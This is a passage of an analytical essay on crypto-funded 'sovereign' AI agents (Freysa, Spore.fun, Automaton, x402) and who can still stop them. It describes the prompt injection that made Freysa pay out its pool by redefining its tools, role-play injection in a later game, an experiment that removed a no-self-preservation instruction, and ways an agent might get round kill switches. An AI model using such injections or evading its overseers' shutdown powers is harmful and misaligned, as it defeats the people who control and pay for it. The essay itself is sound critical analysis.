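Developers can add a guardrail, a filter that checks an agent's messages, and prove that it ran. Jin and colleagues did this with a widely used filter, which caught only 54 percent of the unsafe messages in their test. For each message it missed, the agent could still have presented a valid proof that the filter had checked it. A dishonest developer can also study the filter, which has to be public for the proof to work, and design an agent to get past it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising such a proof as proof of safety.

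Hu and colleagues argue that locking an agent inside a TEE can increase the harm it does if its decisions are flawed or somebody has hacked it. If TEE_HEE had started posting abuse on its second day, its makers could not have deleted the posts. They could have shut the program down, but they would then have lost the account for good unless the program had stored the password somewhere recoverable.

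## Freysa: the prize pool and the claim to be developer-proof

On 22 November 2024, about three weeks after TEE_HEE began posting, another project put an agent called Freysa in charge of a prize pool on Base, a blockchain built on top of Ethereum. Anyone could pay to send Freysa a message, and whoever persuaded it to release the pool could keep the money.

The project has since promoted Freysa as the world's first sovereign agent. The crypto news site Zipp quotes the project's description of an agent that "holds her own cryptographic keys, enabling her to act autonomously without human control". The first game partly supports this, because a language model did trigger a payment of about $47,000. The evidence that developers cannot interfere comes from later designs, in which people can still change or stop an agent.

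### The first game

The developers wrote and published Freysa's instructions. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) quotes the main rule, under which the model would fail if it decided to send the money, "regardless of anything that is said". Under the instructions, this rule could not change under any circumstances.

The model had two tools, approveTransfer and rejectTransfer. A player paid the fee in ether and sent a message, which the program passed to the model along with the instructions. If the model called rejectTransfer, the program kept the pool and the next player paid a slightly higher fee. If it called approveTransfer, the program sent the whole pool to the player and the game ended.

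Freysa decided who got the prize pool, but the rules gave it to people in every case. If nobody had won after 1,500 messages, a one-hour timer would have started, and each new message would have reset it. When the timer ran out, the last player would have received 10 percent of the pool and all the players would have shared the rest, according to ForkLog.

### What a message cost

SourcePulse's *agent by 0xfreysa*, a summary of the game's code repository, gives the fee rule. The first message cost $10 and each later one cost 0.78 percent more than the one before, up to a limit of $4,500. The fee for message *n* was therefore

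*F*(n) = $10 × 1.0078^(*n* − 1), up to $4,500

Seventy percent of each fee went into the prize pool. According to The Block's email interview *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*, 15 percent went back to the players and 15 percent went towards future games.

| Message | Fee | Prize pool (70%) | Players (15%) | Future games (15%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.00 | $7.00 | $1.50 | $1.50 |
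| 100 | $21.58 | $15.11 | $3.24 | $3.24 |
| 482 | $419.82 | $293.87 | $62.97 | $62.97 |

The fee doubled about every 89 messages, so the last 89 brought in roughly half of all the money. The fee would have reached its $4,500 limit at message 788. After 1,500 messages, the pool would have been about $2.65 million.

The reported figures are somewhat higher than the rule predicts. The Block gives the last fee as $449.22, and Willison, in *0xfreysa/agent*, gives $444.36. 482 messages would have raised about $53,000 in fees under the rule. Adding 70 percent of that to the $3,000 starting pool gives about $40,000, but the prize was $47,316. Players paid in ether, so a rise in its price during the week would have increased the dollar figures, although 18 percent is a large gap to explain that way.

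### How the winner got the money

By the morning of 29 November, 195 players had sent 482 messages. Some posed as security auditors, and one told the model that by approving the transfer it would "transcend mere compliance" and build trust between humans and AI. No attempt succeeded until a player known as p0pular.eth sent the last message.

Willison extracted what he thought was the winning conversation from the site. The message opened with a notice of a new terminal session, which made it look like technical instructions. It followed this with an instruction to reply only with a tool call, which discouraged the model's usual apology and refusal.

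Next it correctly restated the agent's purpose, which was to protect the treasury by not releasing funds. But it misdescribed the tools, saying approveTransfer was for incoming money and rejectTransfer for outgoing money. Finally it offered to contribute $100. The model called approveTransfer to accept the supposed gift, and the program paid out the pool.

The winning message kept the model's most important instruction but redefined what its tools did, so the model could make the payment without discarding that instruction. A marketing executive at the security company Huntress gave a different explanation in PYMNTS's *Social Engineering Game Exposes AI's Achilles' Heel, Experts Say*, saying that the winner had simply asked the model to ignore all previous instructions. The message's announcement of a new session may have had some of that effect.

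The name approveTransfer probably helped, because it doesn't show which way the money goes. A tool called payPoolToPlayer would have been harder to pass off as a way of accepting donations.

### A rule in a prompt and a rule in code

Nothing outside the model enforced Freysa's rule. The sentence declaring it unchangeable was prompt text, which, like a player's message, only influenced which response the model was likely to give.

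Even a small failure rate matters when many people can try. If a model has a 99.5 percent chance of refusing each attempt, independently of the others, it has only a 9 percent chance of refusing 482 in a row. Freysa's players could also study the prompt and the source code, and they had a reason to, because at the end of the game a message was worth its fee if it had about a 1 percent chance of winning.

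A rule in code applies after the model requests a payment. An ordinary program checks the request against a fixed condition, such as a list of permitted recipients, and blocks the payment if it doesn't match. Even if a player persuades the model that a payment is a donation, the program blocks it when the recipient's address isn't on the list.

*APort Vault* (2026) describes a later contest with such a check. Players tried to make an agent at a simulated bank pay a recipient its policy didn't allow, and a separate authorization layer stood between the agent and the money. The prizes totaled $6,500, including $5,000 for beating the hardest of five levels. None of the 853 recorded attacks on that level got a forbidden payment through. The level withstood more attempts than Freysa did, although its prize was far smaller and the result doesn't prove it was unbeatable.

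Freysa's developers could have protected the pool completely by giving the program no way to pay a player, but then nobody could have won, so the prompt had to be the only barrier. The OECD's *AI Bot Freysa Manipulated to Transfer $47K Prize Pool* (2024), an entry in a database of AI incidents, treats the payout as an unauthorized transfer that harmed property. That is a strange description, because the organisers had offered the prize for exactly this feat. But the weakness was real, and an agent with the same design that managed somebody's savings would have lost them.

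Code can only enforce conditions a programmer can write down in advance. "Never send more than $100 a day" is easy to code, but "pay whoever makes the best case" requires judgment, which is the reason for using a model. Fixed limits also narrow what the model can decide, and whoever can change the code can lift them.

### The later Acts

The project called its main games Acts. Act II, in early December 2024, repeated the original challenge but capped the fee at $20, because the cost of the first game had put people off. The Block reports that the winner took $12,920 using a method similar to p0pular.eth's. *Freysa AI Explained*, a guide from the crypto payments company Plisio, says the winner filled the conversation with role-play until the model treated it as a new set of instructions.

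Plisio also describes a "guardian angel", a smaller model that screens messages for manipulation before Freysa receives them, but doesn't say when it was added. Players may be able to fool this model too, and adding it doesn't put the rule into code.

Act III asked players to get Freysa to say "I love you" within five messages. The developers revealed the secret prompt gradually over a week. The fee limit was $200, 80 percent of fees went into the pool, and the winner received $20,843. Unlike the first two games, this one had no rule against paying out the pool. The winning reply isn't evidence that the model felt anything.

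Two side games followed. Meme Engine paid $15,632 for contributions to a guide to memes, and Encyclopedia Galactica paid $6,842 for entries in a collection of essential knowledge. The developers kept the full instructions and scoring methods for both secret until later, so players who paid to enter had to trust the scoring.

Act IV ran from 22 February to 12 March 2025 and had no single agent to defeat. According to Plisio, people paid 0.09 ether each to enter more than 1,200 "AI Twins", which competed for influence on a closed social network where humans could not post. The creators of the most influential twins shared a prize pool of more than $200,000.

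Only the first two Acts tested whether the agent could keep a rule against giving money away, and it failed both times. The later games therefore don't show whether the developers ever solved the problem.

### The company and the FAI token

Eternis AI is the company behind Freysa. Its founder, Srikar Varadaraj, discussed digital identity on a podcast three days before the first game. Washington AI Network's *Building Trust in AI and the Future of Digital Identity* (2024) summarises the episode. His ultimate goal was for every digital action to have "a human root of trust", meaning that people could trace it to a human. That goal is hard to reconcile with advertising an agent as free of human control.

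The token, FAI, launched on Base at about the time of the first game. All of its roughly 8.2 billion units went into a public trading pool with 30.1 ether, as onchainlu reports in *Freysa*, a largely admiring technical essay from February 2025. Whoever set up the pool destroyed the tokens that would have let them withdraw its contents. The game also spread the token to players, because the program converted 15 percent of each message fee into FAI and sent it to the player.

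Plisio lists a low of $0.00001267 for Freysa's FAI token on 23 November 2024 and a high of $0.08 on 5 January 2025. At those prices, the whole supply was worth about $104,000 and, six weeks later, about $655 million. By 4 October 2026 it was worth $19.81 million, 97 percent below the high, according to *Freysa (FAI) Self Reported Market Cap Achieves $19.81 Million* (Walen, 2026).

Eternis raised $30 million, according to PANews' *Eternis AI, the team behind Freysa AI, has raised $30 million*, which relays a May 2025 report. Coinbase Ventures confirmed it had invested in the company. Selini Capital, a trading firm, said it took part in a round involving the FAI token but would not comment on the total. Coinranking's *What is Freysa (FAI)?* lists the absence of insider allocations among the token's advantages. If the entire supply started in the public pool, any FAI Selini received must have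 come from someone who had since acquired it.

### From a game to a "sovereign agent"

By February 2025 the project had a much more ambitious design, which divided Freysa's operation into periods called epochs. During an epoch, the agent would run inside a TEE with keys that nobody could extract, and humans could not alter its program. Between epochs, a committee could approve changes if at least *m* of its *n* members agreed. The old TEE would check the new TEE's attestation and pass on the agent's memories, and the new TEE would generate new keys.

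The project then offered the same approach to others. Freysa's *Unleash Your Sovereign Agent*, the instructions for a free software package, explains how to put an existing agent inside one of Amazon's TEEs. In March 2026 the project launched a platform for deploying such agents, according to CMC AI's *Latest Freysa (FAI) News Update* (2026), an automated summary.

Other products have little to do with sovereign agents. Enchanted, an app from August 2025, lets people chat privately with AI models. According to Bankless' *Freysa's Enchanted Mobile App*, it anonymizes queries to commercial models and uses TEEs to guard users' data. Here the hardware protects a person's conversations from the company, a more ordinary use than protecting an agent from its makers. The project's CoinMarketCap profile now begins by calling Freysa "a suite of Personal AI products with a focus on human agency".

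The project also planned to give FAI holders control. Plisio reported that the transition was planned for the first quarter of 2026, but an undated edition of the *Latest Freysa (FAI) News Update* lists it only as a long-term goal. Coinranking says holders are positioned to steer the agent's decisions "as autonomy increases". This would spread control among more people, but the agent would still not be sovereign in Hu and colleagues' sense, because the holders would be a higher power over it.

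### What ran in a TEE, and when

The Block's reports on the early games, Willison's account and SourcePulse's summary of the game's code don't mention a TEE, although later accounts often describe Freysa as if it had always had one. The first game may have used secure hardware for some task, but its result doesn't depend on that, and there is no report of an attestation that players could have checked.

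The evidence improves in February 2025, when onchainlu wrote that Freysa kept its keys and signed transactions inside Amazon's trusted execution environments (TEEs), but estimated fees and sent transactions to the network from outside them. Plisio says that Act IV, which began that month, ran entirely inside TEEs. Plisio gives no attestation to support this, and it repeats the project's sovereignty claims without testing them.

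The project published code that outsiders can examine. Freysa's *TEE Agent*, an undated description of one program, explains how to rebuild it and compare its hash with the one in Amazon's signed statement. The program generates its private key when it starts. For each reply, it signs a record of the model's name, the prompt, the messages, the tools and the response, so a reader could detect whether the prompt differed from the published one.

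However, the signature doesn't prevent anyone from using a different prompt. In the published example, each request includes the prompt, so whoever sends the request chooses it. The model also runs outside the program, which reaches it through OpenRouter, as TEE_HEE does, and the signature can't show that the named model wrote the answer.

According to the same description, an operator keeps control over the program's settings after it starts. The developer writes the operator's address into the program beforehand, and the operator can then change settings by sending signed messages. Some settings can be hidden from the public. The operator can lock a setting so that nobody can ever change it, but outsiders have to check which settings the operator has locked.

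The program also has a service that signs transactions. The example request contains a recipient, an amount and a network address, but no proof that a language model chose the payment. A real deployment might restrict who can use this service, but if it didn't, a developer could spend the agent's money by asking the TEE to sign, without seeing the private key.

*Unleash Your Sovereign Agent* leaves similar powers with the person who deploys the agent. The deployer rents the Amazon machine and enters the agent's passwords and service keys into its configuration, so they can keep copies. If the agent's wallet key is among them, the deployer can spend its funds. The instructions include a command to stop the TEE, and the committee that approves key transfers is optional.

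### Who owned the contracts

Neither The Block nor Willison reports who owned the contract that held the first game's money, or whether the owner could have withdrawn that money. This matters more to a claim of sovereignty than anything in the chat, because an owner who could withdraw the money could have emptied the pool without persuading the agent.

The code is public for a contract that sold Freysa NFTs, which are unique tokens usually linked to pictures. Etherscan, a site for inspecting the Ethereum blockchain, shows that whoever deployed this contract became its owner. Each buyer paid at least 0.25 ether, which went straight to the owner. The owner could also change the web address for the pictures and transfer ownership.

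The contract set a maximum supply for buyers, but a manager appointed by the owner could give away new NFTs without a check against that maximum. The owner had considerable power over the contract, although onchainlu reports that software in a TEE generated Freysa's NFT collection autonomously. The code doesn't show whether a person or a TEE held the owner's key.

### The case for Freysa

In Freysa's defence, its first game was more open than most. Willison is sceptical of contests built on a hidden prompt, but he noted that anyone could inspect this one's prompt and source code. Unlike Truth Terminal, Freysa moved the money through a model's tool call, and no report describes a human approving the payment. Losing to a player also doesn't show that the developers were in control, because they might have been completely locked out of an agent that strangers could still fool.

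The later design also lets developers repair the software, which TEE_HEE's makers could not do. Each repair needs a committee's agreement and must be made in public view. The machines are in Amazon's data centres, which are harder for the developers to get into than the place where TEE_HEE's makers kept their server.

This is a good defence of the modest claim that Freysa's developers published a way to limit and expose their own interference, but it doesn't support the phrase "without human control". Onchainlu, the design's most detailed advocate, concedes that Freysa depended on service keys that humans paid for and calls this a contradiction of its central goal. Onchainlu also doesn't name the committee's members, so readers can't tell whether the developers could approve a change by themselves. In Allen and colleagues' terms, the first game demonstrated automation and some intelligence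 autonomy but not execution autonomy, because nobody tested whether the agent could keep running against its operator's wishes.

### The five questions, for the game and the later design

1. **Who chooses the words?** In the games, the model composed its replies under instructions that the developers wrote. Its answers to The Block came by email through those developers, who could have selected or edited them, though there is no evidence that they did.

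2. **Who can move the money?** In the first game, the model could send the pool to a player, and it is unclear whether the developers could move it as well. In the later design, the key stays inside a TEE, but anyone who can use the signing service, or who supplied the key in the first place, can still spend the funds.

3. **Who can change the code or prompt?** The developers rewrote the instructions from one Act to the next. Under the epoch design, a committee approves new code. The operator of the published TEE program can also change any setting that isn't locked.

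4. **Who can stop the process?** Whoever rents the server can do it alone, and the sovereign-agent package comes with a command for it. Amazon can also shut down an agent on its machines.

5. **Who can withdraw something it needs?** OpenRouter or a model supplier can refuse its requests, and the people who pay for its service keys can stop paying. A committee has no power to make any of them continue.

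## Spore.fun and the agent that must pay for itself

People paid for the computers behind Truth Terminal, TEE_HEE and Freysa, and whoever pays an agent's bills can stop paying them. Spore.fun was meant to remove this dependence by making each agent earn enough to cover its own hosting costs. Its promoters reasoned that such an agent would need no human sponsor and could keep running after its maker lost interest.

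Marvin Tong, the founder of Phala, presented Spore.fun on 24 December 2024, and it opened to the public the next day. In *A self-replicating AI, will Spore.fun be the next Alpha?* (Tong, 2024), he described an ecosystem "completely free from human intervention" in which agents would breed, compete and die. He also warned readers that the game was not designed to make them rich.

### The rules

Each agent was an ElizaOS program running inside a TEE. It began by creating its own memecoin on Pump.fun. The crypto writer 0xjs reports that the agent bought 10.1 percent of the supply, gave 0.1 percent to the ai16z fund and kept 10 percent as its treasury. It was to use this treasury to rent a TEE server on Phala's network.

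An agent could reproduce once its token reached a total value of $500,000. It then sold 10 SOL's worth of its tokens to pay for a child, which received a copy of the parent's settings with random changes, such as to how often it posted. The child launched its own token, kept 10 percent and gave its parent 5 percent. An agent that missed the target within a set period, such as 14 days, was supposed to shut itself down and leave its remaining money to a common treasury.

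The $500,000 was a valuation, and buyers had to spend far less than that to reach it. By Marino and colleagues' figures for Pump.fun, a token's total value is about $69,000 once buyers have put in 85 SOL. The price in the trading pool then rises with the square of the SOL it holds, so the pool must hold about 229 SOL for the total value to reach $500,000. That is a little under $40,000 at the exchange rate those figures imply.

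The first of the project's ten rules was that only AI may create AI, but people had to build the first agent.

### Five generations

In *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) followed the experiment from January to April 2025. They collected 17,214 posts by the original agent, 946 of them new and the rest replies. They also traced the agents' tokens on the Solana blockchain and interviewed two of the core developers for an hour each. Much of their explanation of what went wrong therefore comes from people who built the system.

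The original agent had two children, Adam and Eve, which made up the second generation. The third generation had six agents, the fourth had four and the fifth had one. By 18 May 2025, all 13 descendants were dead and only the original was still running. Its token had a total value of $1.1 million, and its wallet held $114,072.45.

Hu and Rong report that agents issued tokens, posted on X and produced children when they reached the threshold, as designed. They don't say how much rent any agent paid or how each of the 13 died. They conclude that the run was too short to show open-ended evolution, the continual appearance of new traits that Spore.fun was meant to produce.

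The threshold probably did not select for ability. The agents all used the same language model and differed only in their memories and a few settings, and a token's price mostly reflected how excited traders were that week. One developer recalled that speculators poured money into Adam's and Eve's tokens almost as soon as the tokens existed, before either agent had done anything a buyer could judge.

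### The snipers and the patches

Snipers are bots or traders that buy a new token the moment it goes on sale, when the bonding curve makes it cheapest, and try to resell it for more. Spore.fun's agents were easy targets because the wallets that paid for new launches were public. Snipers watched these wallets and bought in the same block of transactions as the launch, which left ordinary buyers with a higher price and the new agent with little money.

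Hu and Rong write that snipers wiped out "Generation 1" this way. They probably mean the first attempts at producing children, because the founding agent survived. The developers hastily wrote a patch that spread the parent's money over seven trial launches and kept the one the snipers had touched least. Six of the seven tokens were bound to fail, so ordinary buyers called this a "pre-announced rug". A "rug" is crypto slang for a project whose makers abandon it and keep the money.

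In the next version, the agent launched tokens one after another and dropped any that attracted suspicious buying. It published a token's address only when the early trades looked normal.

People devised both defences within a few months, although the project was supposed to leave adaptation to natural selection. Hu and Rong ask whether agents that need constant human protection are evolving in the wild or in a "digital terrarium". No agent paid for the repairs. A week of a developer's time would normally cost more than a month of hosting at $50 a day.

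### Adam and Eve

Adam and Eve ran identical code. A developer later proposed adding "community DNA", traits suggested by the public, to their offspring. Adam posted that it wanted "no human-interaction features" in its descendants, while Eve's posts welcomed the idea.

Tong turned the disagreement into two sets of rules. Adam's descendants would launch on Pump.fun with no protection from snipers, in the hope that a few would succeed spectacularly even if many died. Eve's descendants would accept proposals from the public, cap how much each person could contribute, and reserve fixed shares of the money for running costs and for the parent.

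Hu and Rong call the split "emergent self-determination" in one passage, but they deny that it shows intent. A language model generated each post in response to that agent's memory log, and the two logs had diverged because different people had written to the two agents. The researchers add that nobody could reliably reproduce the split, because language models choose words partly at random.

Two agents are also too few to show that their memories caused them to disagree. If a model would accept such a proposal half the time by chance, two copies with identical memories would disagree in half of all trials. A proper test would ask each agent the same question many times, then swap their memories and ask again. Tong gave the posts their consequences by writing them into the rules.

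### Who could end an agent

A Spore.fun rule ended any agent whose token failed, and the developers could also terminate any agent "at will", according to Hu and Rong. Elsewhere in the same study, they describe the agents as evolving beyond their creators' control, which cannot be right if the creators could end them.

Hosting gave the developers' side further influence. Phala advertises Spore.fun as a "closed-loop economy" in which tokens pay for computing, but the agents rented that computing from Phala's own network, so even an agent that paid its rent in full would still depend on the company that had created it. A Spore.fun agent that covered its costs would have reached Level 2 on Qu and colleagues' scale, at which an agent pays for itself but others can still switch it off.

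### How long the survivor's money would last

At an assumed total cost of $50 a day, including its server and model calls, the surviving agent's wallet of $114,072 would last about 2,281 days, or a little over six years, with no further income. If the wallet lost 90 percent of its value, the remaining $11,407 would last about 228 days.

A fall of that size had already happened. Six days into the experiment, 0xjs valued the Spore token at $40 million in total and the agent's own holdings at $4.3 million. By May the token and the agent's wallet had each lost 97 percent of their value.

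| Wallet | Value | Days at $50 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Six days after launch | $4,300,000 | 86,000 (235 years) |
| 18 May 2025 | $114,072 | 2,281 |
| After a further 90% fall | $11,407 | 228 |
| After a further 97.3% fall, like the one before | $3,026 | 61 |

The wallet probably contained little besides Spore tokens in May, though no source lists its contents. The rules had the agent keep 10 percent of its own token, and the wallet was worth 10.4 percent of the token's total value in May, close to the 10.75 percent of the first week. A wallet of dollars or SOL would not have lost value in step with the token.

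If so, even $114,072 is too high, because the agent would have had to find buyers. Suppose the trading pool held as many Spore tokens as the agent did, plus SOL of equal value. If the agent sold everything at once, the number of tokens in the pool would double and the SOL would halve, because the product of the two amounts stays constant. The agent would receive about $57,000, half the listed value, and the price would fall by three quarters. Selling $50 worth a day would barely move the price, but it would take years, and the unsold tokens could lose value in that time.

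### Money from traders and money from customers

In Spore.fun's favour, an agent can pay for hosting with money from token sales as well as with any other income. If the original agent had sold a twentieth of its holdings for $215,000 in dollar stablecoins during the first week, it could have paid hosting fees of $50 a day for almost twelve years without another sponsor.

But those buyers would have been sponsoring the agent, even if they paid in advance and didn't mean to. They would have received tokens from a limited stock rather than a service, and the agent could have raised more money later only if new buyers kept the price up. By contrast, a customer who pays an agent to check a contract each morning has a reason to pay again the next day, whatever the price of a token.

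The two kinds of income also reward different behaviour. A customer stops paying for bad work, which pushes the agent to do better work. A token's price can rise because of a joke, a rumour or a famous person's post. In April 2026 Qu and colleagues still saw only limited evidence that agents could support themselves over long periods in realistic conditions.

### Automaton

Automaton was an attempt to make agents live on what they earn. Conway Research's *Automaton*, the description published with the program's code, tells each agent that the only legitimate way to survive is "honest work that others voluntarily pay for". When an automaton first starts, it generates a wallet and receives a first instruction from its creator. It can then write software, register websites and rent servers, paying in stablecoins.

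An automaton's behaviour depends on its credit balance. With plenty of credit, it uses one of the best available models. As the balance falls, it switches to a cheaper model and drops less important tasks. Near zero, it makes as few model calls as possible while looking for any income, and at zero it stops. A successful automaton can set up a child automaton, give it money and write its first instruction.

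A creator can top up an automaton's balance with a single command, and Conway Research gives an example that adds $5. An automaton that has run for six months may therefore not have earned anything. The creator also has the right to inspect every change the automaton makes to itself.

TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of an interview, reports that in the first week thousands of automatons were running and Sigil, Automaton's creator, was loading server credits $1,000 at a time. The agents used up the credits within minutes, and Sigil had reached the limit on several personal credit cards. If the summary is accurate, agents advertised as needing no human depended on one person's credit.

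Sigil was vague about which agents made money, explaining that an agent with a profitable method, for example on the betting site Polymarket, would keep it secret, as human traders do. This is plausible for trading, where rivals can copy a strategy, but less so for an agent that sells a service, which has to advertise to find customers.

Conway Cloud, the project's hosting service, was meant to let agents rent computers without an account or identity check. In *The Fight for Web4*, Peaster and Christopher (2026) wrote that nobody had yet verified whether it could do so at a meaningful scale.

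*Surviving as an AI Agent*, posted by Tiphis, is a progress report signed by Fortune Cat, an agent on Conway Cloud. The agent had run for over 230 hours and had $7.61 of credit left. It had created 371 child agents, all of them dead. The post lists four ways of making money that "actually work" but doesn't give the revenue from any of them, and it ends with a request for tips.

Running low on money may make an agent less capable. Automaton, for example, switches to a cheaper model when its funds run short. In an experiment that Wang describes in *Securing the Agent Economy*, a small version of Automaton, using a model with 7 billion parameters, faced a simulated shortage of funds. The model could reason about what to do but wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so the program never carried them out. The larger models that Automaton normally uses may not have this problem.

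### How x402 works

Card fees make it impractical for an agent to charge a few cents for a service, so Automaton and many other projects use a payment protocol called x402. It is named after the web's status code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's designers reserved for such payments and which went almost unused for decades.

Suppose a program requests a weather forecast that costs a tenth of a cent. The seller's server replies with code 402, a price and an address to pay. The program signs an authorization to transfer that amount of USDC, a dollar stablecoin. A company acting as a facilitator submits the authorization to the blockchain and pays the network's fee, and the seller's server sends the forecast. The buyer needs a wallet but no account with the seller.

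Promoters often cite the number of these payments, in the hundreds of millions, as proof that agents have formed an economy. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested that claim on Base, one of the main blockchains for x402. The study counted 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million over 280 days ending in June 2026, and followed the money before and after each payment to see whether it reached anyone new.

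Only 15 percent of the payments reached a recipient with no detected link to the payer. Another 64 percent passed between wallets that appeared to be linked, usually because the same wallet had funded them. In the remaining 21 percent, which carried 54 percent of the value, the money went from a wallet to itself or circulated within a closed group of wallets.

For example, a single wallet funded 337 others, which made 31.6 million payments to the collecting wallet of an operator called lnpay. That wallet took in $415,765 and returned 98 percent of it to the original funder. The operator's net cost was about $6,900, since the facilitator paid the network fees. Public rankings sort services by number of payments, so operators have a reason to raise their count. Ling and colleagues do not accuse any operator of deceit, and some linked wallets may be used to keep accounts for real customers elsewhere.

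They could trace only $187,861 from payers with no detected link to a service in the main public catalogue. Independent trade could be as high as $20.3 million, because many recipients are not in the catalogue and some of the linked payments may reflect real business. The lower figure is $671 a day across all of Base, enough to run 13 agents at $50 a day each, while the upper figure would support about 1,400.

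These are limits on what all sellers earned, and a seller need not be an agent. Most of what x402 sells is access to data and software, which an ordinary company can provide. The buyers may not be very independent either. Wallets that paid for services in the catalogue were much busier at some hours than at others, while wallets that paid themselves were almost equally active at all hours. The uneven activity suggests that people were behind many of the service purchases.

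### What sellers earn

Most sellers earn almost nothing. Ling and colleagues found that the catalogue's 25,163 listings on Base led to only 811 payment addresses. Of these, 624 had received a payment, and their median lifetime revenue was $3.96, which would cover less than two hours of running costs at $50 a day. Ninety-seven had received at least $100, enough for two days.

Later figures are no better. In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured 30 days of x402 payments on Base up to early August 2026. They counted 84,314 sellers and $639,049 in payments, an average of $7.58 per seller. They describe this as an active market, but they did not remove payments between linked wallets, so sales to independent customers were probably lower.

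On 2 December 2026, AgentMarketIndex's *How AI agent services make money* listed 96,056 services with measured use. The calls they had received over 30 days were worth $74,931 at advertised prices, or 78 cents per service, and the site warns that this is not money received. The average may hide a few successful sellers, but even the whole sum would have supported only about fifty agents that each cost $1,500 a month.

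### Agents that tried to earn a living

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful public test of whether agents can support themselves. The researchers gave six agents an initial balance of $600 and let them run until it was gone. The agents used several companies' models and had memory, internet access and accounts the researchers had created. Their purpose was to keep themselves going, and the researchers had removed a standard instruction not to pursue self-preservation.

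None of the six agents earned enough to continue. From 9 May 2026 the researchers kept them going with an allowance of $15 a day. On the 85th day a stranger paid $5, a third of a day's allowance, for a book of essays by an agent called sami. Masumori and colleagues count this as the first income any of the agents earned outside a task the researchers had set.

*79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, a post by samiopenlife on sami's blog, reports higher costs and slightly more income than the researchers do. It includes a $50 payment in the second week for building a bot for a client, which the researchers don't mention. Platforms had banned or suspended two of the agent's accounts, and every bid it made on one job market had failed. The $2,370 is exactly 79 days at $30, so it looks like a budget rather than a total of actual bills. The researchers' figures suggest spending of about $1,100, and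 the $50 and the $5 together covered only about 5 percent of even that lower amount.

Masumori and colleagues blame both the agents and their surroundings. A model that could solve a problem it was given was much worse at finding problems worth solving for its own survival. Websites also required phone numbers and tests designed to keep programs out. A more capable model might overcome the first difficulty and still face the second.

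Retellings made the result sound much better than it did in the researchers' account. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* reports that five of the agents ran out of money and shut down, while sami survived as an unsupervised freelancer. In the researchers' account, which runs to mid-June, all six had run out of money and were living on the allowance. People were also repairing the agents' failures and could halt any agent.

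Less formal reports show similar earnings. *12 Days as an Autonomous AI Agent* (kai-agent-free, 2026) reports no revenue from an agent given about $10 and told to cover its own costs. An agent-run project documented by hlteoh37 had taken in $3 after 61 days. These posts are weak evidence about what the best agents could do, because anyone can write one and the agents may have been badly designed.

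Trading would let an agent earn money without customers. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers 3,505 accounts in which agents traded memecoins with their users' real money for 21 days. The agents showed no ability to predict which way prices would move. A second group of agents, which traded mostly with imaginary money, lost some of it and did worse than ordinary human traders on the same market.

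*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents in a simulation, with each managing 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days. Four earned less than a conventional program that restocked the machines by fixed rules. The fifth earned at least as much as the program, so a language model can sometimes run a simple business competently. The ranking changed when the researchers divided each agent's returns by the cost of its model calls, which a self-supporting agent would have to pay.

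### Has any agent covered its costs?

None of these studies, project documents or personal accounts shows an agent covering its full costs from paying customers for a sustained period. The closest is a LinkedIn post, cited by Qu and colleagues, in which an agent's builder says the agent wrote over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week from a publishing platform. That is almost $29 a day, which would cover a cheap agent's running costs. But the claim covers only one week, and a platform that pays for traffic can change its terms or ban the account.

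A profitable agent may exist without anyone having published its accounts. Qu and colleagues also argue that to support itself, an agent needn't be good at every kind of work or earn money all the time. It could do one narrow job well and save its surplus for bad months. Costs are also falling. Qu and colleagues cite a model that its maker says costs about $1 an hour to run, or $24 a day.

At that cost, an agent would still have to sell roughly 1,000 calls a day, since the calls that AgentMarketIndex measured were worth about 2.4 cents each at list price. The average service in the index received about one call a day.

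## What can still stop such an agent

Money alone would not keep an agent running, because other people have to be willing to sell it what it needs. A game developer told Hu and colleagues that most of today's agents "collapse when you cut off data feeds or API access". A program uses an API to access another company's service. Many of the companies that provide these services can stop an agent by refusing its requests, though few set out to control agents.

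### Eight things an agent needs

The table covers a typical agent with a wallet, a token and an account on X.

| What the agent needs | Who can withdraw it | How fast | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | The model company | At once if it closes the account, with notice if it retires a model | Another company's model, or an open-weight model on rented hardware |
| Server | The hosting company or the machine's owner | Minutes | Another host, if a copy of the agent's memory and keys exists elsewhere |
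| Social media account | The platform | At once | Another platform, without the followers |
| Data feeds | Each supplier | At once | Often another supplier |
| Stablecoins | The issuer | One transaction, once it decides to freeze them | Other tokens, which fewer sellers accept |
| Income from its token | Buyers, by losing interest | Hours or days | A new token, or paying customers |
| Blockchain | Usually no single party, though an outage can halt it | Without warning | Another blockchain, but the money stays on the first |
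| Sole control of its keys and passwords | Anyone who kept a copy | At once | None, except replacing the keys and passwords |

Hu and colleagues describe the model company's power to close an account as a kill switch. An agent can get around it by switching to another company, and Qu and colleagues point out that some services already sell model calls for cryptocurrency. But the same character file may produce a rather different character on the new model.

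An agent that uses an open-weight model doesn't need a model company, but it can cost more to run. Allen and colleagues note that 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors can run DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters. If each processor rents for $2 an hour, the agent would cost $768 a day, about fifteen times the $50 a day assumed for Spore.fun's surviving agent. Model companies spread this cost over many customers, which a single agent can't do. A smaller model would be cheaper but less capable.

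Servers are easier to replace. Besides the large cloud companies, independent owners rent out their machines for cryptocurrency through online marketplaces. One of these marketplaces, Akash, reported average savings of 70 to 85 percent compared with Amazon. Allen and colleagues think these networks particularly suit model work that isn't urgent, and an agent that posts every half hour can wait a few extra seconds. But the agent is always running on somebody's machine, and the owner can unplug it. To start again elsewhere, the agent needs a backup of its memory and keys, which is hard to arrange if the keys are never supposed to leave a TEE.

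Losing a data feed can do more damage than losing a server, because an agent without a server stops, while a trading agent whose price feed has frozen may keep trading on outdated prices.

Circle and Tether freeze stablecoins when sanctions authorities ask, so an agent that only posts abuse or loses its followers' money might never have its funds frozen. An agent could also keep its savings in DAI, which Allen and colleagues describe as a decentralised alternative, or in a currency such as SOL, whose price swings widely. It would then have trouble paying suppliers through x402, where nearly everyone uses stablecoins.

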